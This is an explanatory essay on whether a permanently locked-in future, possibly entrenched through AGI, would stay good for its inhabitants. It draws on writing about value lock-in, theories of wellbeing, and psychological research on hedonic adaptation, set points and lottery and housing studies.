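# Whether a permanently fixed long-run future keeps its value for the beings who live in it

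## What does it mean to fix the long-run future, and to keep its value?

Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future, previously open, is very unlikely to change. The idea comes mostly from writers on the very distant future and on advanced artificial intelligence, who fear that whoever holds power at a decisive moment could settle what civilisation pursues for millions of years. They have written mainly about whether that could happen and how to avoid a bad settlement. But suppose the founders, the people who make the choice, set goals that nearly everyone today would approve of, and the goals hold. The inhabitants, those who live under the goals later, mostly had no part in choosing them. They might grow so used to their good fortune that it no longer pleases them, want things that no founder thought of, or be perfectly content with lives that have very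 little in them.

How serious this danger is depends partly on how long the pleasure of better conditions lasts, which psychologists have studied, and partly on what it means for a life to go well, which philosophers disagree about. The question is also ambiguous, because "fixed" and "value" can each mean several things.

### Definitions of lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It defines a feature of the future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. Human extinction fits this definition, as does a case in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global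 coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

They worry most about global value lock-in. This happens when powerful actors, who might previously have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent. One that ends when the civilisation meets aliens after a billion years still counts, as would any that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still having to treat the weather or the DNA of future people as chance.

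Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". They object that a change is possible or impossible only for particular beings, so applying Ord's definition requires saying which beings count and what options they have. This is hard when the order contains beings who were created to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether they are unable to make those changes or just unwilling. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar difficulty about rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A group in power might shape society a certain way and go on doing so indefinitely, with members who could change their minds at any time but never will. MacAskill considers this one of the central cases that the word "lock-in" should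 cover, and a definition based on probability includes it, while one based on the impossibility of escape does not.

Lock-in in this sense can be bad, but some fixed features might be welcome. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, finds lock-in scary by default but accepts that permanent protection of human rights could be good.

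Looking only at the odds has a cost, which Finnveden and colleagues admit. Their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess from the condition of a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. For the inhabitants the difference could be very large. If life under the order turned out worse than the founders expected, the thoughtful society could notice and do something about it. (The three also suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few chosen ones, such as voting or moral reflection, which is a different design from fixing the values themselves.)

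The definition also sets conditions only on the values of powerful actors, so the rest of the population may love or hate the order. Lock-in alone therefore implies nothing about how well the inhabitants' lives go.

### Why it might be feasible

The feasibility argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Founders could store many digital copies of a value specification, the statement of goals that the institution keeps pursuing. Random damage would alter the content only if it hit most of the copies, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Since a written text leaves new cases open, founders could also store minds. These could be AI systems that had studied the goals in depth or, if the technology arrives, emulations of human brains.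 In a hard case, the institution would start up an unchanged copy of the original mind, brief it and ask for a ruling, or brief many copies differently and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution. The purpose is to prevent value drift, which is unplanned change over time in the goals that powerful agents pursue. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could also build enough loyal AI systems that nobody could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They regard the storage and defence steps as solid, and are less sure that AI systems would take on the intended goals and keep them. They are especially confident that stability is feasible for millions of years on Earth, because it would be compatible with complete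 stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think stability over a trillion years is more likely to be possible than not, and they consider the arguments for giving its feasibility a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly robust.

The case they are most confident in is therefore one that a civilisation could reach by not changing. A worry about people tiring of unchanging conditions is also most pressing in that case.

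### What founders might fix

Founders might fix the goals that powerful institutions pursue, the circumstances in which people live, or the makeup of the people. Any of these can stay fixed while the others change.

A fixed goal can leave room for a great deal of change. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule that civilisation keep making its decisions democratically. Under the rule about democracy, each generation could reverse the previous generation's decisions. The goal of keeping knowledge growing could also hold for a million years while people worked on different problems with different instruments in every century, and their discoveries greatly changed how they lived.

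Circumstances can also persist without any agreement on goals. MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are far easier to defend than to attack. Whoever holds each system after the first allocation might then keep it indefinitely or pass it to heirs, so the distribution of resources would stay much the same whatever the owners came to care about.

However, fear of drift could lead an institution with fixed goals to fix circumstances as well. Old goals may give no clear answer in a new situation, so a sufficiently nervous institution could try to keep new situations from arising. It might stop philosophical enquiry that could unsettle its principles and, in the extreme case Finnveden and colleagues describe, halt technological and social change altogether. This would work well enough for a few million years, but they point out that it could be self-defeating over the very long run,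 since a civilisation that stops too early may never leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, and thinks that with enough technology parents could probably choose their biological children's preferences too. Adults might also change their own preferences. He imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become permanently certain that his religion is true, whatever the evidence. If ageing ended, the same individuals might even stay in power.

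It matters which of these the founders fix, because the best-known psychological worry concerns circumstances and makeup, and touches goals only indirectly. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a change's emotional effect while the new circumstances last. For example, someone who moves into a house with a sea view may be delighted for a month but have stopped looking out of the window a year later. A set point is the level of happiness to which, on some theories, a person returns after good or bad events. Both ideas give some ground for concern if inhabitants have minds like those of present-day humans and live in conditions that never vary. But if the specification instead fixes a goal, such as that people go on enjoying their lives, an institution that saw enjoyment fading would have a reason to alter the conditions or, more disturbingly, the people.

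### Four ways of keeping value

Value here means value for the inhabitants, which is different from goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A civilisation could likewise fill a galaxy with beautiful structures that did not benefit anyone living among them.

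A fixed future can keep its value without achieving as much as possible. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, has an entry that defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of most value. According to the entry, classical utilitarians might have to apply the word to a permanent world in which everyone had the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because so much more happiness was attainable. The people in that world could still lead excellent lives from beginning to end, so its founders could have wasted an opportunity without choosing a future that goes bad for its inhabitants.

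It also matters whether they are always the same people. A world that each newcomer finds delightful for eighty years could keep its value through endless generations, even if nobody could bear to live in it for a thousand years. If its inhabitants were immortal, it could not keep its value this way.

Even with all this settled, "keeps its value" might stand for any of four questions:

- Do the inhabitants enjoy the future they live in?
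- Do they want it?
- Do they endorse it, in the sense of approving of the order they live under after proper consideration?
- Is it good for them?

The answers can differ, though in ordinary life they usually agree and are easy to confuse. A smoker on her break wants the cigarette and enjoys it, but on reflection she wishes she had never started, and she is harming herself.

Whole societies can show the same splits. The EA Forum entry sets out Ord's typology of permanent dystopias, which classifies them by whether none, some or most of the people living under an order want it. Where nobody wants it, the order may survive because nobody can organise a change. The entry uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each has good reason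 to comply. The fact that an order persists is therefore not evidence that people consent to it. Where only some people want the order, they impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The desired dystopia is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a fixed future by asking its inhabitants. The entry's example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a technologically brilliant society from which consciousness has disappeared, perhaps because digital minds turned out not to be conscious. Its members might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. On many theories, wellbeing requires consciousness, so no one in that society would be faring well or badly. The example is extreme and depends on unsettled questions about digital minds, but it shows that a population's reports in favour of its own way of life are not enough to settle whether its future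 is good.

Endorsement seems a better test than wanting because it requires reflection, but whoever makes the inhabitants can manipulate it. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI are much more likely to endorse their leader, because someone designed them to, than to secretly dislike the regime, as much of the population does in the usual picture of a dystopia. If no argument could have led them to a different view, it is hard to call their approval considered. But every human upbringing shapes what people later approve of, and we don't conclude that all human approval is worthless. Any test of endorsement therefore needs a limit on how much shaping it allows.

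### Three accounts of what is good for someone

Whether a future is good for its inhabitants depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers commonly sort the answers into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. On the preference satisfaction view, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, in some specified sense of wanting, and the wanted thing must really happen. As the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains, a person who wants to have climbed Everest does not merely want to believe they have. On the objective list view, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys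 them.

For most everyday purposes, nobody has to choose between theories of wellbeing. When a man spends an evening cooking with an old friend he has missed, he enjoys it, he is doing what he wanted to do, and friendship is a standard item on objective lists. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives one reason why such agreement is so common at present, which is that goods like health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many different goals, so people with very different ultimate values can all favour them. Present agreement is therefore weak evidence that the theories would still agree about a future in which technology could supply pleasure without friends, or satisfy people's wants without giving them much of a life. There are already small gaps, since the Happier Lives Institute cites findings that a high income improves life satisfaction (a person's overall judgement of how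 their life is going) more than affect (their felt mood and emotion).

Theories of well-being disagree much more about a future in which everyone lives in what the philosopher Robert Nozick called an experience machine. The machine gives people whatever experiences they find most enjoyable or valuable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and they never know that they are in it. A hedonist has to count this future as very good. On the preference satisfaction view, it is poor for anyone who wanted to write a novel, since no novel exists, but this objection would not apply if the founders had designed people to want only the experiences. A defender of an objective list that includes knowledge would object however people felt and whatever they were designed to want, because they are ignorant of the most basic fact about their lives. It is less clear whether they would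 lack friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version of the machine in which users share a virtual world and can communicate, and friendships made there might be real.

The choice of an account of well-being also determines whether asking if a fixed future is good for its inhabitants differs from asking if they enjoy it, want it or endorse it. For a hedonist, the future is good for them if they enjoy it. On the preference satisfaction view, the answer depends on what they want or, in versions that give priority to informed desires or to desires about one's life as a whole, on something close to endorsement. Only on the objective list view could the inhabitants enjoy their future, want it and endorse it after long reflection, and still be badly off.

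## Do people stop enjoying conditions that stay good?

A well-known psychological theory, the hedonic treadmill, implies that the inhabitants of a fixed future would end up no happier for its good conditions. Research since the 1970s supports only a weaker claim. People get used to many changes, but often slowly or only in part, and some changes still affect them many years later. However, researchers know more about responses to misfortune than to lasting good fortune, and more about how satisfied people are with their lives than about how they feel from day to day.

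### The hedonic treadmill

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the phrase in their 1971 paper *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. They borrowed their model from research on perception, which had found, for instance, that people used to lifting heavy objects judge a moderate weight to be light. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues point out in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (2022) that Brickman and Campbell assumed the laws governing simple sensations also govern how people respond to money, prestige and much subtler pleasures.

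Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain how the treadmill would work. Each person has an adaptation level, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which depends on their past experiences. Anything better than this level is pleasant, but it also raises the level. A pay rise pleases people at first, but then they get used to the new salary. Brickman and Campbell thought that people also compare their situation with other parts of their lives and, above all, with other people, so a pay rise might not please someone whose colleagues got a bigger one. They concluded that everyone eventually returns to neutral, and that only an endless stream of new good things could keep a person happy.

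People could stop enjoying good conditions through habituation, in which a pleasure weakens as it is repeated, or through contrast, in which an outstanding experience makes lesser ones seem dull. A lottery winner who starts eating in expensive restaurants may find after a few months that the meals are nothing special, which is habituation. She may also stop looking forward to fish and chips on a Friday, which is contrast. Contrast would probably do less harm in a world whose conditions stayed equally good, because few experiences would stand out enough to make others seem dull. Habituation is the greater worry there, because it only requires a pleasure to be repeated.

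Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, note that the strict form of the theory implies that people under a cruel dictatorship, with rampant crime and slavery, would be as satisfied as people in a stable democracy with very little crime. Someone choosing between these futures who cared only about the inhabitants' happiness would then have no reason to prefer the democracy, at least once everyone had adapted.

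### The lottery winners and the accident victims

The most famous test of the theory is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 controls from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The prizes averaged about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

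The difference between winners and controls was small enough to be due to chance. The winners took significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events, as the researchers had predicted from the contrast with winning. The accident victims' average was above the middle of the scale, and the researchers described them as happier than might have been expected. Many psychologists took this as good evidence that neither a fortune nor a catastrophe makes a lasting difference to happiness.

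The figures for the accident victims count against that conclusion. Diener and colleagues calculated from the data that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average.) If happiness scores follow the usual bell curve, the average victim was less happy than roughly three quarters of the controls. Reviews of research on spinal cord injuries have found similar gaps, but many of the underlying studies appeared in rehabilitation journals, which psychologists writing about adaptation rarely cite.

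The victims scored above the midpoint, but most people do, so this doesn't prove adaptation either. They were also happier than others would have guessed, but as Diener and colleagues argue, this mainly shows that people are bad at predicting how others feel.

The result for the winners is weak for a different reason. The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so it cannot show that winning makes no difference. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the result into a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. If happiness rises in proportion to the size of the prize, which is doubtful for such large sums, the data are compatible with the average winner being anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations less happy than the controls to 0.7 standard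 deviations happier.

Many of the people the researchers approached did not take part, and those who did may have been unusual. The biggest problem is that nobody had measured the participants' happiness before the win or the accident, so the study could not show whether they had adapted. A lottery winner with an ordinary score might have become happier and then returned to their earlier level, never become happier, or been rather unhappy before the win and much happier after it.

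### Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability

Researchers can learn more by following the same people from before an event until long after it. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a large, representative sample of people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives. Some of them marry, lose a job or lose a spouse during the survey, and researchers can compare their answers from before and after. These answers measure life satisfaction rather than moods or emotions.

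In 2003 Richard Lucas and colleagues found that Germans who married became more satisfied for a short time and then, on average, returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. Diener and colleagues explain that people who reacted most positively to their marriage tended to be above their old level many years later, but others suffered a lasting decline, and the two groups roughly balanced out in the average. The people who gained most in the long run had been less satisfied to begin with. Diener and colleagues suggest that very satisfied people often already have plenty of support from friends and family, so a spouse adds less.

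Even the average may be misleading, because life satisfaction might be falling anyway at the age when people tend to marry. A married person who has returned to an earlier level would then still have gained something. A 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, which Luhmann and Intelisano describe, compared people who married with similar people who did not. The married people again returned to their previous level, but they stayed more satisfied than the unmarried people, whose satisfaction fell over the same years. A good condition can therefore go on benefiting someone even when that person is no more satisfied than before it began.

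People recover more slowly from the death of a spouse. In the German data, widows and widowers took about eight years to regain most, but not quite all, of their lost life satisfaction. Unemployment also has lasting effects, which seem to continue even after people find another job.

The effects of disability are larger still. Lucas used two nationally representative panels to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Among people officially certified as 100 per cent disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level.

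The evidence on divorce is less consistent. In 2006 Diener and colleagues listed it with widowhood and unemployment among the events that had long-lasting effects on life satisfaction. Luhmann and Intelisano, drawing on more studies, report that people on average appear to adapt to it within a few years. It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring this adaptation, since many marriages have presumably been unhappy for some time before they end.

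A 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann and three colleagues combined the results of many such studies. From this and other reviews, Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that people usually adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to bereavement more slowly, while the effects of unemployment and disability are more permanent. The meta-analysis also found that well-being varies most in the first months after an event. Most panels miss this variation because they interview people only once a year.

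The events with the most lasting effects are bad ones, while the happy events in these studies tend to lose their effect within a few years, at least when researchers compare people with their own earlier selves. Much of the evidence that happiness can change permanently is therefore evidence that it can fall, which is less reassuring for a fixed good future than the overall pattern may look. Still, it suggests that a fixed future could keep some of its value if it reliably prevented unemployment and disabling illness. It would spare people losses that do not fade, even if nobody took particular pleasure in being healthy and employed.

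Fujita and Diener looked for lasting change without focusing on particular events. They followed Germans for 17 years and compared each person's average life satisfaction in the first five years with the average in the last five. The difference was statistically significant for 24 per cent of them, and was about two standard deviations or more for 9 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed set point. But the changes could be in either direction, and the people whose satisfaction stayed stable may have been stable because little in their lives had changed. The result does not show how many of them would have become permanently more satisfied if their conditions had improved and stayed better.

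### What survives of the treadmill

Diener and colleagues did not conclude from all this that the theory was worthless. They still regarded adaptation as a powerful force, but proposed five revisions. On their view:

- People's set points are not neutral.
- Set points differ from person to person, partly because of temperament, which twin studies suggest is partly inherited.
- One person can have several set points, for different aspects of well-being.
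- Set points can change.
- People differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

If people's set points are above neutral, complete adaptation to permanently good conditions would leave most of them mildly happy, rather than in the neutral state that Brickman and Campbell described. In about three quarters of the samples that one review covered, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion. Most people were also above neutral in groups as different as the Amish, the Maasai of East Africa and the Inughuit of Greenland. With complete adaptation, founders who hoped to make the inhabitants much happier than people are now would be disappointed, but the inhabitants would not find their lives empty.

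Having several set points makes it harder to say whether someone has adapted at all. In the survey data that Diener and colleagues examined, pleasant and unpleasant emotions both declined over the same period of life in which satisfaction with work and home increased. A person could therefore become more satisfied with their job while feeling less pleasure day to day. Diener and colleagues also followed Australians over eight years and found that changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage were only moderately correlated.

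Most long-term studies ask about life satisfaction and not affect, so they would miss moods adapting faster than judgements. Affect may recover quickly after a disaster. Diener and colleagues mention a 1982 study in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. They might still have been much less happy than before they were injured, so the study does not show full adaptation. Diener and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether moods adapt faster than judgements. If they do, panels that measure only life satisfaction will overstate how long the pleasures of good conditions last. That would be a serious problem for a hedonist and a smaller one for someone who thinks that people's own judgement of their lives is what counts.

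Diener and colleagues also based their claim that set points can change on comparisons between nations and on experiments that try to make people happier. In one experiment, people who performed several acts of kindness on one day each week became happier. In another, several exercises that people did over the internet produced gains that lasted at least six months. These results are encouraging, but six months is too short to rule out slow adaptation. People in such experiments also keep doing something, whereas the worry about a fixed future concerns good conditions that would be there without people doing anything.

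### Lottery prizes in Sweden

Researchers who follow people through a marriage or a divorce cannot fully separate the effects of the event from the effects of being the sort of person who marries or divorces. Lotteries avoid much of this problem because chance decides who wins how much. Lindqvist and colleagues used Swedish lotteries to find out whether the benefits of a windfall last.

The researchers studied three kinds of prize. They matched winners of a monthly subscription lottery with non-winners of the same sex and year of birth who held the same number of tickets. For two scratch-card lottery prizes, one paid as a lump sum and the other in monthly instalments, they compared people who had won different amounts in the same year under the same rules. Statistics Sweden surveyed the players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, with a letter that did not mention lotteries. It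 received responses for 69 per cent of the 4,840 cases in the sample. The researchers published their analysis plan before they received any of the answers, so they could not choose a method because it gave an interesting result.

They measured four outcomes, which differ in how far they depend on judgement or feeling.

| Outcome | What people reported | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
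|---|---|---|---|
| Financial satisfaction | A judgement of their finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | A judgement of their life as a whole | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | A mixture of judgement and feeling | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | Good and bad feelings in the past two weeks | 0.013 | No |

The gain in life satisfaction shows no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect was 0.058 standard deviations, if anything larger than in the whole sample. The year someone won was not random, however, so early and late winners may differ in other ways. Only satisfaction with finances seemed to decline over time. Lindqvist and colleagues conclude that people had certainly not adapted completely to their windfall after more than a decade.

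The benefit was small, though. An effect of 0.037 standard deviations is about 0.07 points on the survey's 0-to-10 scale. The researchers estimated that $100,000 improved long-run well-being about as much as shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes in total.

The results for affect are less reassuring. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were positive but so small that there might have been none, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as the one on life satisfaction. The winners may have been delighted at first and then got used to being richer, which would fit the treadmill, or the money may never have done much for their everyday mood. Everyone answered the survey at least five years after winning, so the study's data cannot separate these explanations. For the same reason, the lasting gain in life satisfaction might be what was left of a much larger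 one.

Earlier lottery studies were too small to fill the gap. Three of them reported that winning improved mental health. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that one of these, by Mikael Lindahl in 2005, had only a 6.5 per cent chance of detecting the largest effect consistent with their own data. When a study with so little power does find a statistically significant effect, it exaggerates the size almost sevenfold on average. A Dutch study that measured happiness six months after the draw found no significant effect, but its estimate was also imprecise.

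Lottery winners also differ from the inhabitants of a prosperous fixed future because they become richer than their neighbours as well as richer than they were. If much of their lasting satisfaction came from being ahead of other people, a civilisation could not produce it by making everyone equally rich. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the two effects. The case is still relevant to conditions that stay good because most winners spent the money slowly, and their extra wealth was detectable well over a decade later. However, they could keep putting the money to new uses.

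### New houses in Latin American slums

A house offers much less variety than money. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) studied what happened when very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received better houses. TECHO, a Latin American charity, provided the houses to randomly chosen families. In *Do material improvements make people permanently happier?*, an article about the experiment, Galiani describes the families' previous homes as made of cardboard, tin and plastic, usually with dirt floors. The new houses measured six metres by three and had insulated walls, a tin roof that kept out the rain, and a raised floor that protected against damp and floods. They had no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing.

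Families who received new houses were substantially more satisfied after 16 months than families who had not, but eight months later, on average, about 60 per cent of the gain had disappeared. The decline was similar across measures, from satisfaction with the quality of the house to satisfaction with quality of life. One might have expected people not to adapt to better housing, because Frederick and Loewenstein's influential 1999 review of hedonic adaptation had suggested that people do not get used to changes in the basic necessities of survival.

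If the gain kept shrinking at the rate that removed 60 per cent of it in eight months, it would halve about every six months, and only about 6 per cent would remain two years after the 16-month mark. But it might equally have levelled off at 40 per cent of its original size. Galiani and colleagues compared only two points in time, so we cannot tell which happened. The evidence of fading is also weaker than the evidence of the initial benefit, because how long families had lived in their houses was not random in the way that receiving a house was.

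The results also don't show how much pleasure the families took in being warm and dry. The families rated their satisfaction, and Klausen and colleagues discuss the possibility that some apparent adaptation is just a change in how people use words or numbers. A mother who scores her house 8 out of 10 in the first year and 6 in the second may enjoy it less, or she may enjoy it as much as before but now imagine a house with a kitchen when she thinks of a 10. Whatever score she gives, her children still sleep on a dry floor, which is good for them on any account that values health for its own sake.

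The Swedish and Latin American results may not conflict. Any rapid fading among the lottery winners would have ended before the survey began, and a survey ten years later might have found that the houses had a small lasting effect. The results could also differ because money can pay for a holiday one year and shorter working hours the next, while a house of 18 square metres stays much the same. Neither experiment tested this last explanation, but if it is right, founders would do better to give people lasting resources than to settle every detail of how they live.

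### Years, not generations

All of these studies begin with a change in someone's life and follow its effects for months or years. The longest interval is 22 years, between the earliest Swedish lottery wins and the survey. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen to someone who lived in the same good conditions for a thousand years.

Even over shorter periods, people who had married or won money went on changing jobs, having children and falling ill, so the researchers were observing one steady improvement while much else in people's lives changed. A future that fixed nearly all of its inhabitants' circumstances might produce more adaptation than any of these studies found. People born into that future would also never have known anything else, while the studies' participants could remember life before they married or moved house.

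## Would people born into good conditions be held to a set point?

Since most inhabitants of a fixed future would never have lived in any other conditions, studies of people who marry or win lotteries cannot show how happy they would be. It is more useful to compare populations that grew up in different circumstances, such as the citizens of rich and poor countries, or Americans in the 1950s and the 2000s. These comparisons give no sign that genes hold a population to a fixed average, and people who grow up with wealth, safety and rights seem happier than people who grow up without them. But many countries that were already rich have become much richer without their people reporting much more happiness. Researchers disagree about whether people's feelings have stayed the same or only their answers have.

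### Twins and the inherited set point

*Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) presents the best-known version of set-point theory, which holds that a person's happiness varies around a mostly inherited level. If so, someone born with a gloomy temperament would be gloomy even in a wonderful world.

Lykken and Tellegen measured the well-being of several thousand middle-aged twins with a questionnaire. Identical twins have the same genes, while non-identical twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in happiness, genes are the likely reason. Researchers use such comparisons to estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Lykken and Tellegen put the heritability of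 happiness at 44 to 52 per cent. Education, family income, marital status, social status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3 per cent of the differences.

Growing up in the same home doesn't seem to explain why identical twins are similarly happy. In an essay for Times Higher Education, Lykken describes 69 pairs of identical twins who grew up apart, unaware of each other, and still had very similar happiness scores.

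Anyone's score also reflects passing events, such as a bad week at work. To isolate the stable part, Lykken and Tellegen retested some of the twins after 4.5 and 10 years. They compared the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores with the correlation between that person's earlier score and their identical twin's later score. If the first correlation were 0.5 and the second 0.4, half of the variation in scores would be stable, and four fifths of that half would be common to both twins. They estimated that the stable part was about 80 per cent heritable. In his essay, Lykken reports that among 130 pairs retested after nine years, the twin's old score predicted a person's new score as well as the person's own old score did, which would suggest a figure close to 100 per cent.

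Other studies have also found that the long-run level of well-being is more heritable than momentary mood. Luhmann and Intelisano report that heritability averages 30 to 40 per cent across studies of well-being, but is between 70 and 95 per cent for its long-term level and at most 35 per cent for momentary affect. Some of the assumptions behind these estimates are doubtful. For instance, researchers usually assume that the twins' parents paired up at random, but spouses tend to have similar levels of well-being.

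The 1996 paper also suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. In *Happiness* (2001), a debate with Csikszentmihalyi, Lykken called this comparison mistaken, though he still thought that genes largely determine a person's average level of happiness. He thought both could be true because genes influence happiness mainly by affecting what people do and which surroundings they seek out, and people can resist or redirect these tendencies. For example, someone with an inherited inclination to stay at home might be unhappy for decades, then become happier after joining a choir.

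If Lykken was right about this, the effect of a person's genes depends partly on what their society offers. A restless, inventive person might do well in a future with plenty to explore and badly in one that banned new inventions.

### What height shows about heritability

Although Lykken and Tellegen did not intend it, their comparison with height shows that a trait can remain highly heritable while its average level rises. In rich countries, genetic differences account for most of the differences in height between people. Yet the average height in many countries rose by several centimetres during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the main cause. Children were eating better and had fewer infections. Tall parents still tended to have tall children, but nearly everyone became taller than their grandparents.

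Heritability describes how people differ from one another. In the simplest model, the total variation is the variation due to genes plus the variation due to surroundings, and heritability is the genetic share of that total. If genes contribute 1 unit and surroundings contribute 2, heritability is one third. If everyone's conditions then improve by the same amount, the average rises, but neither source of variation changes, so heritability is still one third.

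Luhmann and Intelisano point out that heritability is higher in populations whose members live in similar surroundings, even if genes have the same effect. If genes account for 1 unit of variation and surroundings for 2, heritability is one third. If the variation due to surroundings fell to a quarter of a unit, heritability would rise to 80 per cent. In a fixed future where everyone lived in equally good conditions, nearly all the differences in happiness might be genetic. This high heritability would not show that conditions had stopped mattering, because it would be the same whether the inhabitants were ecstatic or miserable.

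Identical twins often differ in well-being, so high heritability does not imply that a person must return to a single level of happiness. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a proposal to replace the set point with a set range. Under this proposal, lasting circumstances could keep someone near the top or the bottom of their range.

Average happiness might still level off, as average height has in several rich countries. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* describes a theory of this kind by the psychologist Robert Cummins, who compares happiness to body temperature. On his view, people's minds keep their happiness at around 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Terrible conditions can force it down, but once conditions are tolerable, further improvements don't raise it. Twin studies can't test this claim, because they compare people within a population and the claim is about the population's average.

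### Differences between nations

Countries differ in happiness even when their conditions have been stable for a long time. If people adapted completely to their conditions, only differences in temperament would make one such country much happier than another. Diener and colleagues compared reports from the early 1980s for several nations that differed greatly in wealth and human rights. The nations also differed in life satisfaction and in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotion, although their circumstances had been much the same for many years. In a larger comparison from 1995, wealth and human rights both strongly predicted a nation's average well-being. Researchers at *The Economist* later found that nine characteristics, including income per person, life expectancy, political stability and divorce rates, could account for 85 per cent of the differences between countries.

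Diener and colleagues add a more direct argument against full adaptation. If people reacted only to change, a country's growth rate should predict its happiness, and its level of wealth should not. A review of the research found that the level of wealth strongly predicts national well-being, while the effects of changes in wealth are inconsistent across studies. This is some of the best evidence that people can benefit from good conditions they have always had.

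There are other possible explanations. Rich countries also tend to be democratic, healthy and peaceful, so a comparison between countries can hardly separate the effects of these conditions. A model with nine predictors can fit a modest number of countries partly by luck. And people in different cultures may talk about happiness differently, or be more or less willing to choose the top of a scale.

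In *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, Proto and Rustichini (2013) tried to remove the influence of factors specific to each country, such as a cultural habit of giving cheerful answers. Life satisfaction still rose clearly with income per person up to about $15,000 a year (in 2005 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices), then flattened out. The probability of reporting the highest level of satisfaction was more than 12 per cent lower in countries below $5,600 than in those at about $15,000. This suggests people gain a good deal when their country escapes poverty, and much less from later growth.

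National averages can also change a lot. Luhmann and Intelisano cite Russia and Greece as countries where average well-being shifted alongside major economic or political changes. These shifts would be hard to explain if inherited set points determined the average, since a country's gene pool barely changes in a decade.

### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, and that richer countries are usually happier than poorer ones. But a country does not seem to become happier as it grows richer over the long run. This pattern is called the Easterlin paradox. In the United States, average happiness stayed flat or fell slightly over about seven decades while real incomes more than tripled.

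The paradox does not seem to be limited to income. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that it also holds for the Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and life expectancy. Happier countries score higher on the index, but in many countries the score has grown substantially over the long term without people becoming any happier. This casts some doubt on the idea that healthier and better educated generations will automatically be happier.

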